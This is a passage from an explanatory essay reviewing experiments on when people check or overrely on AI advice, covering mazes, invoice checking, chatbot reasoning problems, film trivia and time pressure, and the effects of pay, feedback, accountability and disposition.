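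The assumption that Dan never rejects a correct invoice matters a lot. If he spoiled one correct invoice in ten, as Ben did, and each of those also cost $100, his checks would lose more money than they saved at a 5% error rate, even if they took no time.

### People in mazes

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested whether people behave as if they weigh the effort of checking against its benefits in this way. Most earlier experiments had found that explanations from an AI didn't reduce overreliance, and the researchers suspected this was because checking the explanations took about as much work as doing the task. For example, someone estimating the calories in a photographed meal gets little help from an AI's guess for each ingredient, because she would have to guess them all again to check it.

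The study used mazes because their difficulty could be controlled. Crowd workers in the United States saw a maze with four possible exits, only one of which was correct. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% that people managed alone in pilot tests. For some participants, the AI also highlighted its path on the maze. When its suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall, so people could check it by following the line.

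Participants first practised alone, then with the AI, and learned after each maze whether they had been right. One in five of the AI's practice suggestions was wrong. In the main part they got no feedback, so they had to judge the AI's error rate from the practice.

The first experiment, with 340 people, varied difficulty with mazes of 10 by 10, 25 by 25 and 50 by 50 squares. People who saw only the suggested exit accepted more wrong suggestions in medium mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the path made no detectable difference in small mazes, where finding the way is about as easy as following a line. Highlighting reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, where the line saves most of the work. In medium mazes, the estimated effect was about half as large as in the largest mazes and could not be distinguished from zero.

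The second experiment varied how hard the explanation was to follow. Another 170 people received the path in words ("left, up, right") and had to trace it themselves. In medium and large mazes, they accepted more wrong suggestions than people with the highlighted path, and the researchers found no difference between them and people who had received no explanation. These tedious explanations apparently didn't raise trust just by being there, although Buçinca and colleagues had suggested that an explanation may do so. One weakness is that the researchers compared new recruits with people from the first experiment instead of randomly assigning everyone at the same time.

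The researchers then tried to make the errors impossible to miss. For 15 people, the path turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of them accepted a wrong suggestion. The group was tiny, and each person saw about three wrong suggestions. The colouring also worked only because the researchers knew where each path went wrong, and a real AI that could mark its mistakes so precisely could usually correct them.

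To vary the benefit of being right, the researchers paid 114 people working on the largest mazes a bonus of one cent per correct maze in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. People overrelied on the AI less when the bonus was larger. The highlighted path also reduced overreliance, apparently by more than the larger bonus did (estimates of 2.47 for the path and 0.93 for the bonus, on the scale of the researchers' statistical models).

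The rule shows how weak the one-cent incentive was. If one suggestion in five is wrong and a check always finds the error, a check is worth 10 cents with the large bonus and a fifth of a cent with the small one. Standard pay in these experiments was $4 for 20 minutes, or 20 cents a minute. At that rate, 10 cents pays for half a minute of checking, and a fifth of a cent pays for less than a second. In the earlier experiments, people received a flat fee, so a wrong answer cost them nothing. Highlighting the path still led them to reject more wrong suggestions in the largest mazes, so at least some of them were checking for reasons other than money. A few participants said they enjoyed the mazes.

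The last experiment, with 76 people, measured how much money people would give up to avoid effort. Participants chose five times between solving a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and solving one that also came with an explanation for fewer credits. The smaller sum started at 50 credits and changed after each choice, rising when the person turned down the explanation. The gap between the final sum and 100 credits showed how much the person valued the explanation. People gave up about 17 more credits for a highlighted path in medium mazes than in small ones (95% credible interval 5 to 29), and about 19 more for a highlighted path than for one described in words (10 to 28). In the medium mazes, 100 credits were worth 10 cents, so 19 credits were worth just under two cents.

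Vasconcelos and colleagues conclude that overreliance is a strategic choice, though they allow that people may weigh the costs and benefits subconsciously. The experiments show that people respond to effort and reward and will pay a little to avoid effort, but not that someone who accepted a wrong exit had considered checking it and decided not to. Maze answers are also unusually easy to verify, because an unbroken line from the start to an exit proves that the exit is right. Few explanations from real AI systems prove that the answer is right.

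### How unpleasant is thinking?

The rule treats effort as a drawback, and part of that drawback is that checking feels bad. *The Unpleasantness of Thinking* (David, Vassena and Bijleveld, 2024) combined 170 studies, covering 4,670 people and 358 tasks. All the studies used NASA's Task Load Index, a questionnaire on which people rate, among other things, how much effort a task took and how frustrated they felt. The tasks ranged from computer exercises to simulated flights by fighter pilots and operations on real patients.

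People rated more effortful tasks as more frustrating, by an average of 0.85 points for each extra point of effort (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.96). The researchers tested whether 15 factors changed this relationship and found only that it was weaker in studies from Asia. Education, work experience and control over the task made no detectable difference. So a skilled professional may find checking about as unpleasant as a novice does, if it takes them the same effort.

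The finding is a correlation between averages, so some other feature of the tasks could cause both ratings. David and colleagues adjusted for ten such features and found almost the same relationship. They also point out that millions of people play chess, and suggest that such activities are pleasant despite the effort. Average frustration was only about 35 on a scale of 100, so most of these tasks were not very frustrating.

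Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026), in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?*, object that the question about effort measures how difficult a task was, not how intensely people thought. They add that the tasks may not have included thinking that people started on their own initiative, which theories of intrinsic motivation predict will feel better the more effort people put in. If they are right, the evidence shows that difficult tasks are frustrating but leaves open whether thinking is. The distinction may matter little for a reviewer assigned to check AI answers, but it matters more for a student who is curious whether a chatbot's claim is true.

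How hard people try also depends on whether they think they can succeed. David and colleagues describe a 2008 experiment by Richter and colleagues, who gave people a mental task at four levels of difficulty and measured how their hearts and blood vessels responded. Effort rose with difficulty until the task became impossible, and then people stopped trying. In the rule, d is close to zero when a check is impossible, so a reader who has no way to verify a claim probably won't try.

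People's dislike of effort also limits how much thinking designers can ask of them. In *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, published in Communications of the ACM, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva says that users of consumer products typically abandon systems that make them think, no matter how much the thinking improves their decisions.

### A doctor with limited attention

Dan's rule lets him check fully or not at all. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, use a more flexible model from economics called rational inattention. The person in the model can look into a case as closely as she likes, but removing more uncertainty takes more effort, and the effort is greater when she is hurried or has several things to do. She weighs that effort against the value of a right decision.

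In this model, a person stops looking once she reaches a level of confidence that depends on how much effort attention takes. If a right decision is worth 1, a wrong one 0, and λ is the effort per unit of attention, that level is exp(1/λ) ÷ (exp(1/λ) + 1). If she is already that sure before she starts, she doesn't look at all. This resembles the sufficiency threshold that Chaiken and her colleagues proposed, except that here the threshold follows from the effort of attention and the value of being right.

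ESMT Berlin's *Workplace machine learning improves accuracy, but increases human's workload, too* (2023) illustrates the results with a doctor and a rare disease. We can use the model's formulas to put numbers on such a case. Suppose 5 patients in 100 are sick. A machine rules out the disease with certainty for 80 of the 95 healthy patients and flags the other 20 patients, including all 5 who are sick. Suppose also that a hurried doctor stops looking when she is 90% sure, and an unhurried one when she is 99% sure.

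| Per 100 patients | Hurried, alone | Hurried, with machine | Unhurried, alone | Unhurried, with machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients she looks into | 0 | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Sick patients she misses | 5 | 1.6 | 0.96 | 0.15 |
| Healthy patients she calls sick | 0 | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| All wrong diagnoses | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Cost of effort (1 = value of one right diagnosis) | 0 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 2.2 |

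The hurried doctor working alone is 95% sure that any given patient is healthy, so she examines nobody and misses all five sick ones. With the machine, each flagged patient has a 25% chance of being sick, so she is uncertain enough to examine them. She works harder and makes fewer mistakes overall, but she now calls some healthy patients sick. The unhurried doctor was already examining everyone, so the machine reduces her work.

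Boyacı and colleagues find that the machine never lowers average accuracy, but it can increase one kind of error and add to a person's mental effort when she has least to spare. A hospital that bought the machine to relieve overstretched doctors might end up increasing their mental effort.

In the model, deference is also sometimes clearly justified. Suppose that half the patients are sick, that the machine again misses none of them, and that 95% of those it flags have the disease. Working alone, the hurried doctor would look into every case and get 10 in 100 wrong. With the machine, she is more than 90% sure about every patient, so she accepts its answer each time, makes no effort, and gets fewer than 3 in 100 wrong. Her overreliance rate is 100%, but she makes fewer errors than she would alone.

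This argument is mathematical rather than observational, and it assumes the doctor knows exactly how reliable the machine is. Someone who knew that could never be less accurate than the machine, because she could always follow it. The shortfall that Vaccaro and colleagues found in their two meta-analyses therefore suggests that people in many of those experiments misjudged the AI or themselves, and that the effort of checking can't be the whole explanation.

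### Rare errors and unknown error rates

Rare errors weaken checking in two ways. They can make it no longer worth the effort, which is why Dan stopped, and they make people who do check more likely to miss an error. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer for occasional double jumps, and they missed more after the first half hour. Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in 2005 that people searching cluttered images for tools, a task much like screening luggage, missed a far larger share of the tools when tools were rare.

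In the rule, that means d, the share of errors caught, falls along with e, the error rate. If Dan's AI were wrong 4% of the time and he still caught 60% of errors, a check would be worth $2.40 and he would make it. If he became less attentive because errors were rare, and caught only 40%, the same check would be worth $1.60 and he would have good reason to stop. But a reviewer whose attention has dropped can't simply decide to be alert again, so part of this effect is not a choice. Airport security services deal with it by inserting images of fake weapons into the X-ray stream, which gives screeners more to find. An employer could similarly insert known errors into an AI's output.

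Dan also has to know e, the AI's error rate, which he can learn only by checking. Suppose that his AI is wrong 5% of the time. He checks 100 invoices, catches three of the five errors and concludes that the error rate is 3%. Under the rule, he should stop checking at 3% but continue at 5%. Once he stops, he finds no more errors that could correct his estimate. If his estimate were too high, he would keep checking and gradually correct it, so the estimates that stay wrong are the ones that are too low.

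Short experience misleads people in the same direction. If an AI is wrong 5% of the time and reviewers catch 60% of its errors, about 54% of reviewers would find no errors in their first 20 checks and start out with the impression that the system makes none. Participants in the maze experiments could judge the AI's accuracy more easily, because the researchers told them after every practice maze whether the answer was right.

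A check therefore also provides evidence about the AI's other answers, a benefit the rule leaves out. Even when a single check isn't worth $2, Dan may benefit from checking one invoice in twenty, chosen at random, and having a colleague check some of the same ones to see how many errors he misses. If one supplier's invoices turn out to be wrong more often, he can check only those.

### Choice or lapse

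Two-system theory and the cost-benefit account both predict that people check more when more is at stake and when checking is easier. In two-system theory, the stakes affect people's motivation to think carefully, and the difficulty of a check affects their ability to do so. The maze results fit either account, and Petty and Cacioppo could have predicted most of them. The results do contradict the idea that people overrely on AI whatever the circumstances, which Vasconcelos and colleagues set out to challenge.

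The accounts make different predictions about someone who learns that an AI is wrong more often than she thought. If she is weighing the effort of checking against its benefits, she should check more from then on, even if the AI's answers look as polished as ever. If she is relying on fast impressions, the news should make little difference once she has forgotten it, and she will check only when an answer looks odd.

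The two accounts also differ when checking is easy and the stakes are high. The cost-benefit account predicts almost no overreliance in such cases, whereas two-system theory predicts it whenever nothing about the answer prompts doubt. The reporter who lost his job over invented quotations could have checked them against the original sources in a few minutes. Skipping that check was a sensible gamble only if he thought an error was extremely unlikely.

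Confidence can also help show whether people skip checks knowingly. A person who does should be about as sure of the answer as the AI's record warrants. In the experiment by Marcoccia, Capraro and colleagues, people with AI advice were less accurate but about twice as confident, which doesn't look like knowingly taking a risk. This isn't conclusive, because someone who has had good experiences with AI may have good reason to be more confident than its accuracy on a particular set of questions warrants.

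The two accounts differ on how an enforced wait before answering works. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that such steps reduce overreliance by making it take more effort to accept the AI's answer. In that case, a 30-second wait should do little for a reviewer who can spend it answering email, because accepting still takes her no extra effort. Under two-system theory, the wait might still help her by interrupting her first impression.

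Like the ELM, the cost-benefit account can explain almost any result after the fact. An economist can say, for instance, that the Greek teachers thought AI marks were more accurate, so they saw less reason to check them. To test that, researchers would have to ask people what error rate they expect before observing whether they check.

The rule is also hard to follow. Working out e, d, L and c for each invoice would take Dan longer than checking it, and he often can't tell how hard a check will be until he has begun. He has to judge quickly which invoices to check, and that judgment is itself fast thinking. It may serve him nearly as well as the calculation would if it comes from long experience with reliable feedback. But if he goes by how tidy an invoice looks, he will skip invoices he should check and feel that he is using his time sensibly.

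## Experiments that change people's motivation to check

If people accept wrong answers because they have too little reason to check, a stronger reason should make them more selective about what they accept. The 50-cent bonus in the maze experiments did reduce overreliance, but mazes are unusually easy to check. Other researchers have tried pay, feedback, penalties and accountability on harder tasks. Some have asked whether people who enjoy thinking, or who distrust AI, check without an added incentive.

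### A chatbot that is wrong half the time

The most detailed evidence comes from three experiments by Shaw and Nave, which, together with a small extra sample, covered 1,372 people and 9,593 answers. Everyone worked on seven problems adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test and typed in their own answers. People with access to a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4o could ask it anything or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to about half the problems, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short justification either way.

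The first experiment had 359 participants in a university laboratory. The 121 without a chatbot solved 45.8% of the problems. The other 238 could consult one, and they solved 71.0% of the problems on which it was right and 31.5% of those on which it was wrong. They consulted it on slightly more than half of the problems and followed 79.8% of the wrong answers it gave them.

The last figure is an overreliance rate, and it overstates the harm because some people who accepted a wrong answer would have got the problem wrong anyway. Wrong answers lowered accuracy by 14.3 points (from 45.8% to 31.5%), and people asked the chatbot on 52.8% of the problems. If the chatbot affected only the people who asked, their accuracy fell by about 27 points. So out of every 100 people who asked and got a wrong answer, about 80 accepted it, and roughly 27 of those would otherwise have been right. Most of the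 rest would have gone wrong alone, often by making the same mistake.

Across the chatbot's right and wrong answers, people who had it solved about 51% of the problems, five points more than people who didn't. Someone who solves 46% of such problems alone would do no worse on average by copying a source that is right half the time. But people did poorly on selectivity, which was only 13 points even though simple arithmetic would have exposed many of the wrong answers. People with the chatbot were also more confident (77% on average, against 65% without it), and their confidence did not reliably fall as the number of wrong answers rose.

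The second experiment, with 485 people, gave about half of them 30 seconds for each problem. The deadline lowered accuracy by 13 points on problems where the chatbot was available (from 51.9% to 38.9%) and by 14 on a single problem where Shaw and Nave withheld it (from 46.9% to 32.6%). It also lowered the share of the chatbot's right answers that people accepted from 80.3% to 67.4%, and the share of its wrong answers from 74.6% to 72.3%. Selectivity, the difference between these shares, fell from about 6 points to about −5, but a change of that size could easily be chance (p = 0.10). Some people may also have run out of time before they could enter a right answer from the chatbot. The deadline lowered accuracy without clearly making people worse at telling good advice from bad, perhaps because they were not very selective even without it.

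### Adding pay and feedback

In the third experiment, with 450 participants, Shaw and Nave offered 238 of them 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and told them after every problem whether they had been right. The other 212 received neither the bonus nor the feedback.

| Measure | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, when people asked | 87.6% | 92.2% |
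| Wrong answers accepted, when people asked | 80.0% | 57.7% |
| Selectivity | 7.6 points | 34.5 points |
| Problems solved without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Problems solved when the chatbot was right | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Problems solved when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Accuracy lost when the chatbot was wrong | 11.7 points | 18.7 points |

People with pay and feedback accepted slightly more of the right answers and far fewer of the wrong ones, as the ELM predicts for people with more reason to think. Their override rate for wrong answers rose from 20.0% to 42.3%. These rates cover only the problems on which people chose to ask the AI, and the bonus may also have changed which problems they asked about.

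The accuracy figures are less encouraging. When the chatbot was wrong, people with pay and feedback solved 45.5% of the problems, compared with 30.7% for the other group. But they also did much better without the chatbot, so they had more right answers to lose. Wrong answers from the chatbot lowered their accuracy by 18.7 points compared with working alone, against 11.7 points for the other group. The larger loss could be chance, because each person solved only one problem without the chatbot, but there is no sign that pay and feedback reduced it.

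For the same reason, the chatbot helped them less. People without pay or feedback did better with it than without it (49.6% against 42.4%), while people who had both did about equally well either way (63.3% and 64.2%). The chatbot was right half the time, so it had little to offer people who could solve almost two thirds of the problems themselves.

Shaw and Nave's paper is a preprint, and nobody appears to have published a direct replication. They acknowledge that the Cognitive Reflection Test measures one kind of reasoning and that each person used the chatbot in a single session. The third experiment is hard to interpret mainly because it combined pay with feedback, so we can't tell which made people more selective.

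### What feedback does by itself

Feedback gives people information as well as a reason to try harder. It can teach them that the chatbot makes mistakes and, on these problems, that the obvious answer is usually wrong. Someone who learns that her first two answers were wrong may begin to distrust any answer that comes easily. Since the chatbot's wrong answers were always the obvious ones, that habit alone would lead her to reject them and keep the right ones.

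People who used the chatbot once or never also improved with pay and feedback, from 44.7% to 64.6%, which fits this explanation well. Learning about the chatbot's reliability can't have helped them much, so they must have tried harder or learned something about the problems.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied feedback without paying participants for right answers. In their third experiment, 420 psychology students answered 30 two-option questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then returned to five of them with advice from an AI. In the main condition, they exchanged messages with a language model instructed to argue for a particular answer. On the first four questions, the model argued either for the right answer every time or for the wrong one every time. On the fifth, which was the question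 the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), the model always argued for the wrong answer. Some students learned the correct answer after each conversation and others did not.

| Students who gave up their correct answer on the fifth question | AI had been right four times | AI had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| With feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Without feedback | 38% | 48% |

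Without feedback, students who had just heard the AI argue for four wrong answers were about as easy to persuade as those who had heard it argue for four right ones, with no reliable difference between the groups. With feedback, students learned which assistants to believe, and those with the unreliable one resisted its arguments much better.

But feedback made students with a reliable assistant more likely to accept a wrong answer from it. They had learned that the assistant was usually right, and they applied that rule to a false argument on a question they had been almost certain about. In the ELM's terms, a good record is a cue, and feedback strengthened the cue. Chaiken's sufficiency threshold would explain the result similarly, because four correct answers in a row could give a student as much confidence as she wanted.

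The chatbot in Shaw and Nave's third experiment was right about half the time. Jones and colleagues also studied an assistant that was right half the time, and found that students who disagreed with it and received feedback switched to its answer less often over time, from 77% on the first question to 54% on the fourth. If people in Shaw and Nave's experiment had learned only that the chatbot was unreliable, they should also have accepted fewer of its right answers, but they accepted slightly more. So either they were examining individual answers or they had learned to avoid the obvious answer, and only examining answers would help them on a different kind of problem. An experiment with separate groups for pay and for feedback, and with some problems where the obvious answer is correct, could distinguish these explanations.

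### Paying people to admit ignorance

A person who can't tell whether an AI's answer is right can decline to answer instead of accepting or rejecting it. Shaw and Nave did not measure this option, but it is the main subject of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), which reports five experiments with 3,132 people.

Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, so that the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, would almost always get the answers wrong. Everyone could leave a question blank or say they didn't know.

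In the first experiment, with 314 people, those without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, while those who could consult the AI declined 6%. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with 310 new people, using stored wrong answers instead. This time, people declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

The other three experiments added financial stakes. People in the stakes groups gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and received nothing for declining. In Study 2, the researchers explained the stakes once and asked people how confident they were after every question. In Study 3, they dropped the confidence ratings, which might have encouraged guessing, and repeated the stakes beside each question. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically, so people couldn't avoid seeing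 it.

| | No AI, no stakes | No AI, stakes | AI, no stakes | AI, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2: declined | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Study 2: correct | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
| Study 3: declined | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Study 3: correct | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Study 4: declined | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| Study 4: correct | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

Having money at stake improved accuracy by 5 to 7 percentage points when people had AI. Part of the gain in Study 3 probably came from consulting the AI less, since people with money at stake consulted it on an average of 4.5 of the six questions, compared with 5.3 for people without. In Study 4, everyone saw the AI's answers, so people with money at stake must have rejected more of them. Even so, people with both AI and money at stake were right about half as often as people who had no AI.

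Money had little effect on how often people said "I don't know". It raised the rate by a few points in Studies 3 and 4 and made no detectable difference in Study 2. People with AI always declined to answer far less often than people without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken the effect of money, but they found no evidence of this, since the effect was small whether or not people had AI.

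In Study 3, people with AI and money at stake answered 16% of questions correctly, declined 8% and so got about 76% wrong. Under the study's payment terms, that works out to an average loss of 6 cents a question. People without AI lost about half a cent, and anyone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

Under this payment rule, people should answer whenever they think they are more than 50% likely to be right. In Study 2, people with stakes rated their confidence at 73.5 out of 100 on average when they had AI and 37.7 when they didn't. By their own estimates, people with AI usually had good reason to answer. Raising the stakes would not change that, because a bigger prize also gives people more reason to submit an answer they believe. People with AI would have declined more often only if they had doubted it.

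Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the drop in declining can't reflect sensible use of a reliable tool, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But participants didn't know that the researchers had picked questions to defeat it. When the researchers put the questions to GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three got the hardest one wrong but were often right about the others. Someone used to such systems could reasonably expect a decent answer about a film. The researchers have also not yet tested whether declining drops as much when the AI is usually right.

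Their argument about lost knowledge is stronger. Without stakes, people with AI answered more questions than people without it but got far fewer right, so some must have set aside answers they knew. That is harder to justify, because a person who remembers a red turtle has her own evidence against the AI's claim that it was green.

### Penalties on a task that people can't do

Haduong and Smith (2024, *Raising the Stakes*) used penalties to create what they call performance pressure. Crowd workers read hotel reviews and judged whether each was genuine or fake. They then saw a prediction from a simple AI model and could revise their judgment. The researchers picked the reviews so that the model was wrong on half of them, and gave the workers no feedback.

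Some workers received a flat payment. Others could earn bonuses, which the researchers presented as money the workers could lose. Each error cost 80 cents out of a possible $2 on eight high-stakes reviews, and 10 cents out of a possible $1 on eight low-stakes reviews. The analysis covered 85 people.

Haduong and Smith conclude that pressure improves the use of AI advice. People whose first judgment was wrong switched to correct advice more often on high-stakes reviews than people on flat pay did. However, high stakes did not make people better at keeping a correct judgment when the AI contradicted it, and low stakes made them worse. All the effects were tiny, about 0.02 on a scale where 1 would mean that everyone in one group did better than everyone in the other. Final accuracy was 48% with flat pay and 49% with bonuses.

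Those accuracy figures are close to the 50% expected from guessing. People couldn't tell fake reviews from genuine ones, so thinking harder gave them nothing to check the AI against. The penalty may also have been weaker than it looked, because three errors wiped out the high-stakes bonus and a person who was guessing would expect to make four. A second experiment, with 76 people, added an explanation that highlighted the words behind each prediction. The benefit of high stakes was no longer detectable, and low stakes were again associated with worse resistance to wrong advice.

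Under the rule for when to check, higher stakes make little difference if a check has almost no chance of finding the error. Haduong and Smith's reviews come close to this case. The reflection problems are at the other extreme, because anyone who adds up the prices of the bat and the ball can find the mistake. The film questions fall in between, since a person could catch an error if she remembered the scene.

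### Answering to someone else

In the 1990s, researchers on automation bias tried another kind of motivation. They made people accountable, so that they expected to have to justify what they had done. Wilkins, in a thesis at Arizona State University, describes earlier research, much of it by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, in which accountability reduced some biases and encouraged more complex thought.

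In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick reported that people showed less automation bias on a simulated flight task when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. This doesn't show that every kind of accountability makes people careful. If Dan, the invoice reviewer, were accountable to his manager for the number of invoices he clears in a day, he would have a reason to check fewer of them.

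The same researchers had less success with professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested airline pilots who flew aircraft with computerised displays, using simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed or misled them. Imposing accountability on the pilots made no significant difference to their performance. When the researchers reanalysed the data, they found that pilots who said they felt accountable for their performance were more likely to double-check the automation and less likely to make errors.

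The two studies may differ for several reasons. Airline pilots already answer for their passengers' lives, so an experimenter's request to justify their decisions may have added little. Pilots are also hard to recruit, and a small sample can miss a moderate effect. The finding about pilots who felt accountable is only a correlation. A conscientious pilot may both feel responsible and check his instruments, in which case making another pilot feel responsible might not change how he flies. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) had earlier tested accountability as a remedy with two groups of people, and it also reported its results by whether participants felt accountable.

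Accountability can also make people rely more on AI. Suppose Dan's manager would blame him for wrongly overruling the AI but excuse him for following it when it was wrong. He then has a personal reason to accept answers he doubts. Haduong and Smith describe a 2023 study by Lior Gazit, Ofer Arazy and Uri Hertz, who surveyed managers and found that the pressure of responsibility overrode logical reasoning and made the managers' reliance on AI less appropriate. The managers described what they would do, which may differ from what they do at work.

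### People who need no inducement

Some people may check AI answers more than others even when they get no reward for it. Shaw and Nave gave their participants a short version of the Need for Cognition scale, three questions about trust in AI and a two-minute test of fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). In the first experiment, scores on these measures were only weakly related to each other, so the people who trusted AI weren't simply those who disliked thinking.

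Trust was the strongest predictor. In Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people whose trust scores were one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer after asking for it (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 6.7). Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. People with higher trust were also more likely to ask. Trust again predicted following in the second experiment, with or without a deadline.

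However, people answered the questions about trust after they had finished the problems. Someone who has just copied four answers from a chatbot may report more trust in AI because she did so. In the third experiment, some people had also just learned how often they were wrong. The trust scores may therefore partly result from relying on the chatbot, so lowering someone's trust may not reduce her overreliance by a matching amount. If her trust in all AI answers fell equally, she would also reject more of the right ones.

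Need for Cognition had weaker and less consistent effects. In the first experiment, people who enjoyed thinking consulted the chatbot less and solved more problems when it was wrong. But once they had consulted it, they were not reliably less likely to follow a wrong answer. The odds of following one were an estimated 0.74 times as high for each standard deviation increase in score, with a confidence interval from 0.36 to 1.51, which is compatible with a large effect or with none. The second experiment also found no reliable relationship. Shaw and Nave had to combine all three experiments to find that people who enjoyed thinking were more likely to override a wrong answer and solve the problem themselves.

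So the enjoyment of thinking may protect people mostly by leading them to try a problem before they ask for help.

Jones and colleagues also found that students with a high Need for Cognition were the best at resisting persuasion. But the assistants argued for right answers as well as wrong ones, so resisting persuasion doesn't show that a student was selective. A student who never changed her mind would have resisted perfectly while also rejecting the correct arguments.

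In the first experiment, Shaw and Nave also measured the need for cognitive closure, which is how strongly a person wants a definite answer and dislikes uncertainty. It didn't predict accuracy or how often people used the chatbot, but people who scored higher were more likely to adopt its answers once they had asked (odds ratio 2.1, with a confidence interval from 1.05 to 4.25). The result only just reached significance and was one of many tests, so it needs repeating. If it holds, it might help explain why so few people in the film experiments said that they didn't know, since an AI that always gives an answer would appeal most to people who are uncomfortable without one.

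### What money, accountability and disposition change

Money changes what people do with an AI's answers, but its effect on accuracy depends on whether they can find the errors. The clearest gains in selectivity came on the reflection problems, where feedback may have contributed. On the film questions, money led people to ask the AI less and override it more, which recovered only part of the accuracy they had lost by using it. On the hotel reviews, money changed a few judgments but didn't affect accuracy. All these payments were small, and Marcoccia and colleagues point out that larger sums, or a risk to someone's reputation, might have a larger effect.

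Money also did little to correct people's confidence. In Study 2 of the film experiments, people with AI were about as confident with money at stake (73.5) as without it (75.9). In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, pay and feedback didn't reliably change confidence either. Telling people when they were wrong did change whom they believed, but Jones and colleagues' results show that it can also lead people to trust a generally good AI too much.

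Employers can hold people accountable without paying for every answer, but the experiments on accountability are old and used cockpit automation, not AI that writes fluent explanations. Shaw and Nave list personal accountability among the influences that researchers have yet to test on their kind of task. The evidence from pilots also suggests that the responsibility people already feel may matter more than responsibility that others impose.

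Differences in disposition are harder to use. An employer could select reviewers who enjoy thinking, but the relationship between Need for Cognition and overriding wrong answers was too weak to detect reliably in a single experiment with several hundred people, so it would be little use for predicting how any one applicant would behave. To change the behaviour of existing staff, an employer would do better to look at what their pay and appraisals reward. Most of the experiments with money paid for correct final answers, so participants earned as much for accepting a right answer as for rejecting a wrong one. If Dan's company instead gave him a bonus for every error he reported, he would have a reason to check more invoices, but also to find fault with good ones.

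## Experiments on ability: time, workload and knowledge

A bonus for every error Dan reports won't help if he can't find the errors. To check an invoice, he needs a few minutes, no other work competing for his attention, some knowledge of tax rules, and the purchase order to compare it with. Together these make up the ability condition. He can lack any one of them while having the others, and extra time won't make up for a missing purchase order.

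### Working against a clock

In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) invented a task in which everything participants need is on the screen. Crowd workers prescribed medicines to sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own treatment rules, for example that migraine, thirst, bloating and low blood pressure together call for tranquillisers. Sometimes two medicines would work, and the better one covered more of the symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% and a wrong one 20%, and it gave a reason that was easy to check against the rules.

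To create time pressure, the researchers put two timers on the screen. One counted down the session. The other showed a recommended 60 seconds for each alien and turned red when the time ran out, but people could keep working. In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, some with the timers and some without. The table leaves out a group that received a mixture of the three kinds of help. Accuracy counts choosing the second-best medicine as half right.

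| Help from the AI | Timers | Wrong or second-best advice accepted | Accuracy | Seconds per alien |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | – | 66% | 86 |
| None | Yes | – | 51% | 44 |
| Advice shown with the question | No | 41% | 77% | 76 |
| Advice shown with the question | Yes | 59% | 74% | 41 |
| Advice shown after a first answer | No | 36% | 79% | 79 |
| Advice shown after a first answer | Yes | 44% | 76% | 55 |

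When the advice came with the question, the timers raised overreliance by 18 points and nearly halved the time people took. Overreliance rose less when people had to answer before seeing the advice, and the researchers call that rise marginal.

The timers hardly reduced accuracy among people with AI advice. The advice was wrong or second-best for 40 aliens in every 100, so an 18-point rise in overreliance means people accepted about seven more such recommendations per 100 aliens, some of them for medicines that worked. People without AI did far worse under the timers. Showing advice with the question raised accuracy by 11 points for people without timers and by 23 points for people with them. People in a hurry may therefore be right to rely on an AI more, even though their overreliance rate rises.

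It's also not clear that these people were short of time. Under the timers, they spent 41 seconds per alien when they saw the advice immediately, well below the 60 seconds the screen recommended. Everyone had the same 20 minutes, and the best performer in each group won $3. The timers seem to have made people feel rushed, which partly reflects their goal of getting through the queue and not only their ability.

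An earlier experiment by the same team, with 159 people, alternated five-minute blocks with and without timers. Overreliance on advice shown with the question was 51% without timers and 56% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers noticed that people who had worked under the timers kept the same pace after the timers were gone. If this habit lasts longer than a few minutes, reviewers who are rushed during busy months may keep checking hastily when they have more time.

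People who accepted more bad advice in the first ten minutes of the main experiment also tended to accept more in the last ten. In an exploratory analysis, the half of the participants who overrelied less beat both the AI alone and the people without AI, while the other half generally did not. Under the timers, the half who overrelied more did better on hard aliens when they had to answer before seeing the advice (70% against 55%), which suggests that delaying the advice is more useful for some people and questions than for others.

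### Whatever came first

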